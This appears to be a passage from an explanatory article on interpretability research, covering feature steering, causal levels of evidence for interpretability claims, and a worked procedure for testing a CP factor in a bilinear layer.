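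Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the features' labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, the features came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

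Their selection included a filter based on the output score, but removing it made only a modest difference. Better labels therefore seem to explain much of the gain, although tuning each feature separately probably helped. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches. This is reasonable for showing that some features affect what their labels describe, but a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. They also found that the language model judge had scored some answers 0 for a concept they clearly included.

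Studies appear to disagree about whether interpretable features are useful for steering. Arad and colleagues rarely found features with both high input scores and high output scores, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between interpretability and usefulness across several models and autoencoder designs. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found that labels based only on a feature's activity predicted the effects of steering surprisingly well. Differences in what the studies measured may explain some of the disagreement. A feature gets a high input score only if it responds to the same tokens that it promotes, so a baseball feature that responds to "pitcher" and promotes "innings" could score low even though its label is right.

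### Which evidence supports which claim?

Three papers from 2026 try to state more generally what researchers may conclude from such tests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

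- if some activations predict refusal, the refusal is decodable from them, but the model may not use them to decide;
- if changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be the only mechanism;
- if a model complied with a particular harmful request, a counterfactual claim says which change would have made it refuse that request.

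An accurate description of a feature's activity is evidence of association, so it can't show that the network uses the feature. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction to represent the concept. The direction may mix several concepts or affect the output in an unusual way.

A counterfactual is easier to test in a network than in a patient, because researchers can rerun the network on exactly the same input with one feature removed. This shows how that edit changes the output for that input, but the result may not carry over to other inputs. Researchers also have to decide what to hold fixed, including whether to let later layers compensate for the missing feature.

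Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. They attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

Different tasks may need different degrees of identifiability. For sorting inputs into two classes, it is enough to know the representation up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Steering may need only the subspace that contains a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs individual coordinates. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that combining similar autoencoder features improves steering, which is consistent with this view. Steering may therefore not require unique factors.

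Guo and colleagues studied the gap between what features are associated with and what intervening on them does in four language models. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the gap is.

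In their broader comparison, Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of removing a feature in two ways, by fitting a line between the feature's activity and the output and by using the network's gradients. Where removal had any effect, the gradient method got its direction right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the fitted line. The fitted line did worse than guessing partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It used only the feature's activity at the last token, so it predicted zero for features active only earlier in the text.

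They also report that steering moved activations almost entirely outside the directions in which their test activations varied. They compared at most eleven prompts at a time, though, and the differences between eleven points span at most ten dimensions, so almost any direction in a language model would lie mostly outside that space. Gradients predicted the interventions well, which is a better argument for using them.

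Hu and colleagues point out that a successful intervention can show that a part matters without revealing which operation it performs or how it works with other parts. They describe experiments on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. The two sides were therefore partly redundant, which no test of one side alone could have shown. For a network, this suggests removing features in pairs as well as one at a time.

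They also recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A uniqueness theorem assumes a choice of unit without testing it, so a researcher who starts with neurons, or with the terms of a CP decomposition, should check whether a larger or smaller unit explains the behaviour better.

### Checking one CP factor

These tests can form a sequence for checking a single CP factor from a bilinear layer, starting with the one that takes the least work. A failure at any step is a reason to reject the feature, or at least its current description.

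| Test | Reject if | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit from new random starts | The factor does not return | An accident of one start | Errors that every fit repeats |
| Null model | The best factor in an untrained layer fits the description equally well | Chance, or structure already present in the inputs | Whether the description is accurate |
| Written prediction | Nobody can say when the factor should be silent | A description adjusted to fit the results | Whether the prediction is true |
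| Held-out test | The factor responds to near misses or misses clear examples | A description that fits only the original examples | Untested inputs, and whether the network uses the factor |
| Intervention against baselines | Other edits of equal size have the same effect | A factor that the network ignores | What the factor does, and whether other parts could replace it |
| Rival decomposition | Other parts predict new results equally well and are easier to describe | The rivals that the researcher tried | Rivals that nobody has tried |

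In the earlier neuron (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄), x₁ and x₂ respond to cooking, and x₃ and x₄ respond to computer code. Suppose x₁ responds to quantities and x₂ to ingredients, and an analyst who has looked at the neuron's activity only on recipes proposes the description "an ingredient with its quantity".

The analyst refits the CP decomposition from ten random starts and checks whether each run recovers the same w, v and p. If the decomposition is unique and the fit is accurate, every run will. If some runs return a blend of this neuron and another, the analyst should reject the factor until a more accurate fit recovers it consistently.

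To test whether training the layer produced the feature, the analyst uses a null model, an untrained copy of the layer given the same texts. Suppose the trained factor ranks a recipe above other text 95% of the time. The analyst compares this score with that of the best untrained factor, because the analyst also picked the trained factor from many. If the best untrained factor scores 94%, there is no good evidence that training this layer produced the feature. If it scores 70%, the analyst can continue the check.

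Before seeing any new text, the analyst predicts in writing that the factor will activate on "two cups of flour", will not activate on "flour" alone or on computer code, and will make words such as "stir" more likely. The prediction should also cover negative values of w·x and v·x, because their product stays the same when both change sign.

Suppose a held-out test includes the phrase "two cups of flour", with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The factor's activity is 6, as predicted, and it is 0 for "flour" alone. But the activity is also 6 on a program with x₃ = 2 and x₄ = 3, so the analyst has to reject the description, even though the factor is unique and passed the earlier tests. A new description that covers both recipes and code would need testing on fresh examples.

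To test whether the network uses the factor on the recipe, the analyst removes it by subtracting 6p from the layer's output, which leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged. The analyst then compares the effect with that of baseline edits of the same length, which is 3 if p has a length of 0.5. Suppose removing the factor lowers the model's score for "stir" by 0.40, while an edit along a random direction lowers it by 0.02 and one along the leading principal component lowers it by 0.10. This is good evidence that the network uses the factor on recipes. If the principal component edit also lowered the score by 0.40, the analyst should reject the claim that this factor has a special role.

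The factor's activity is 6 in both the recipe and the program, so swapping it between them would change nothing. The later layers receive the same vector, 6p, from the factor both times, so they must use other information to tell a recipe from a program.

The obvious alternative decomposition gives each job its own easily described part, x₁x₂ or x₃x₄, and differs from the neuron only on text that is both a recipe and a program. If x₁ and x₃ are both 2 and x₂ and x₄ are both 3, the neuron's activity is (2 + 2) × (3 + 3) = 24, while the two parts add up to 12. The real layer would give 24, so an analyst should keep the CP factor to predict the layer's response to every possible input, but replace it with the two parts to explain what the layer does with ordinary text.
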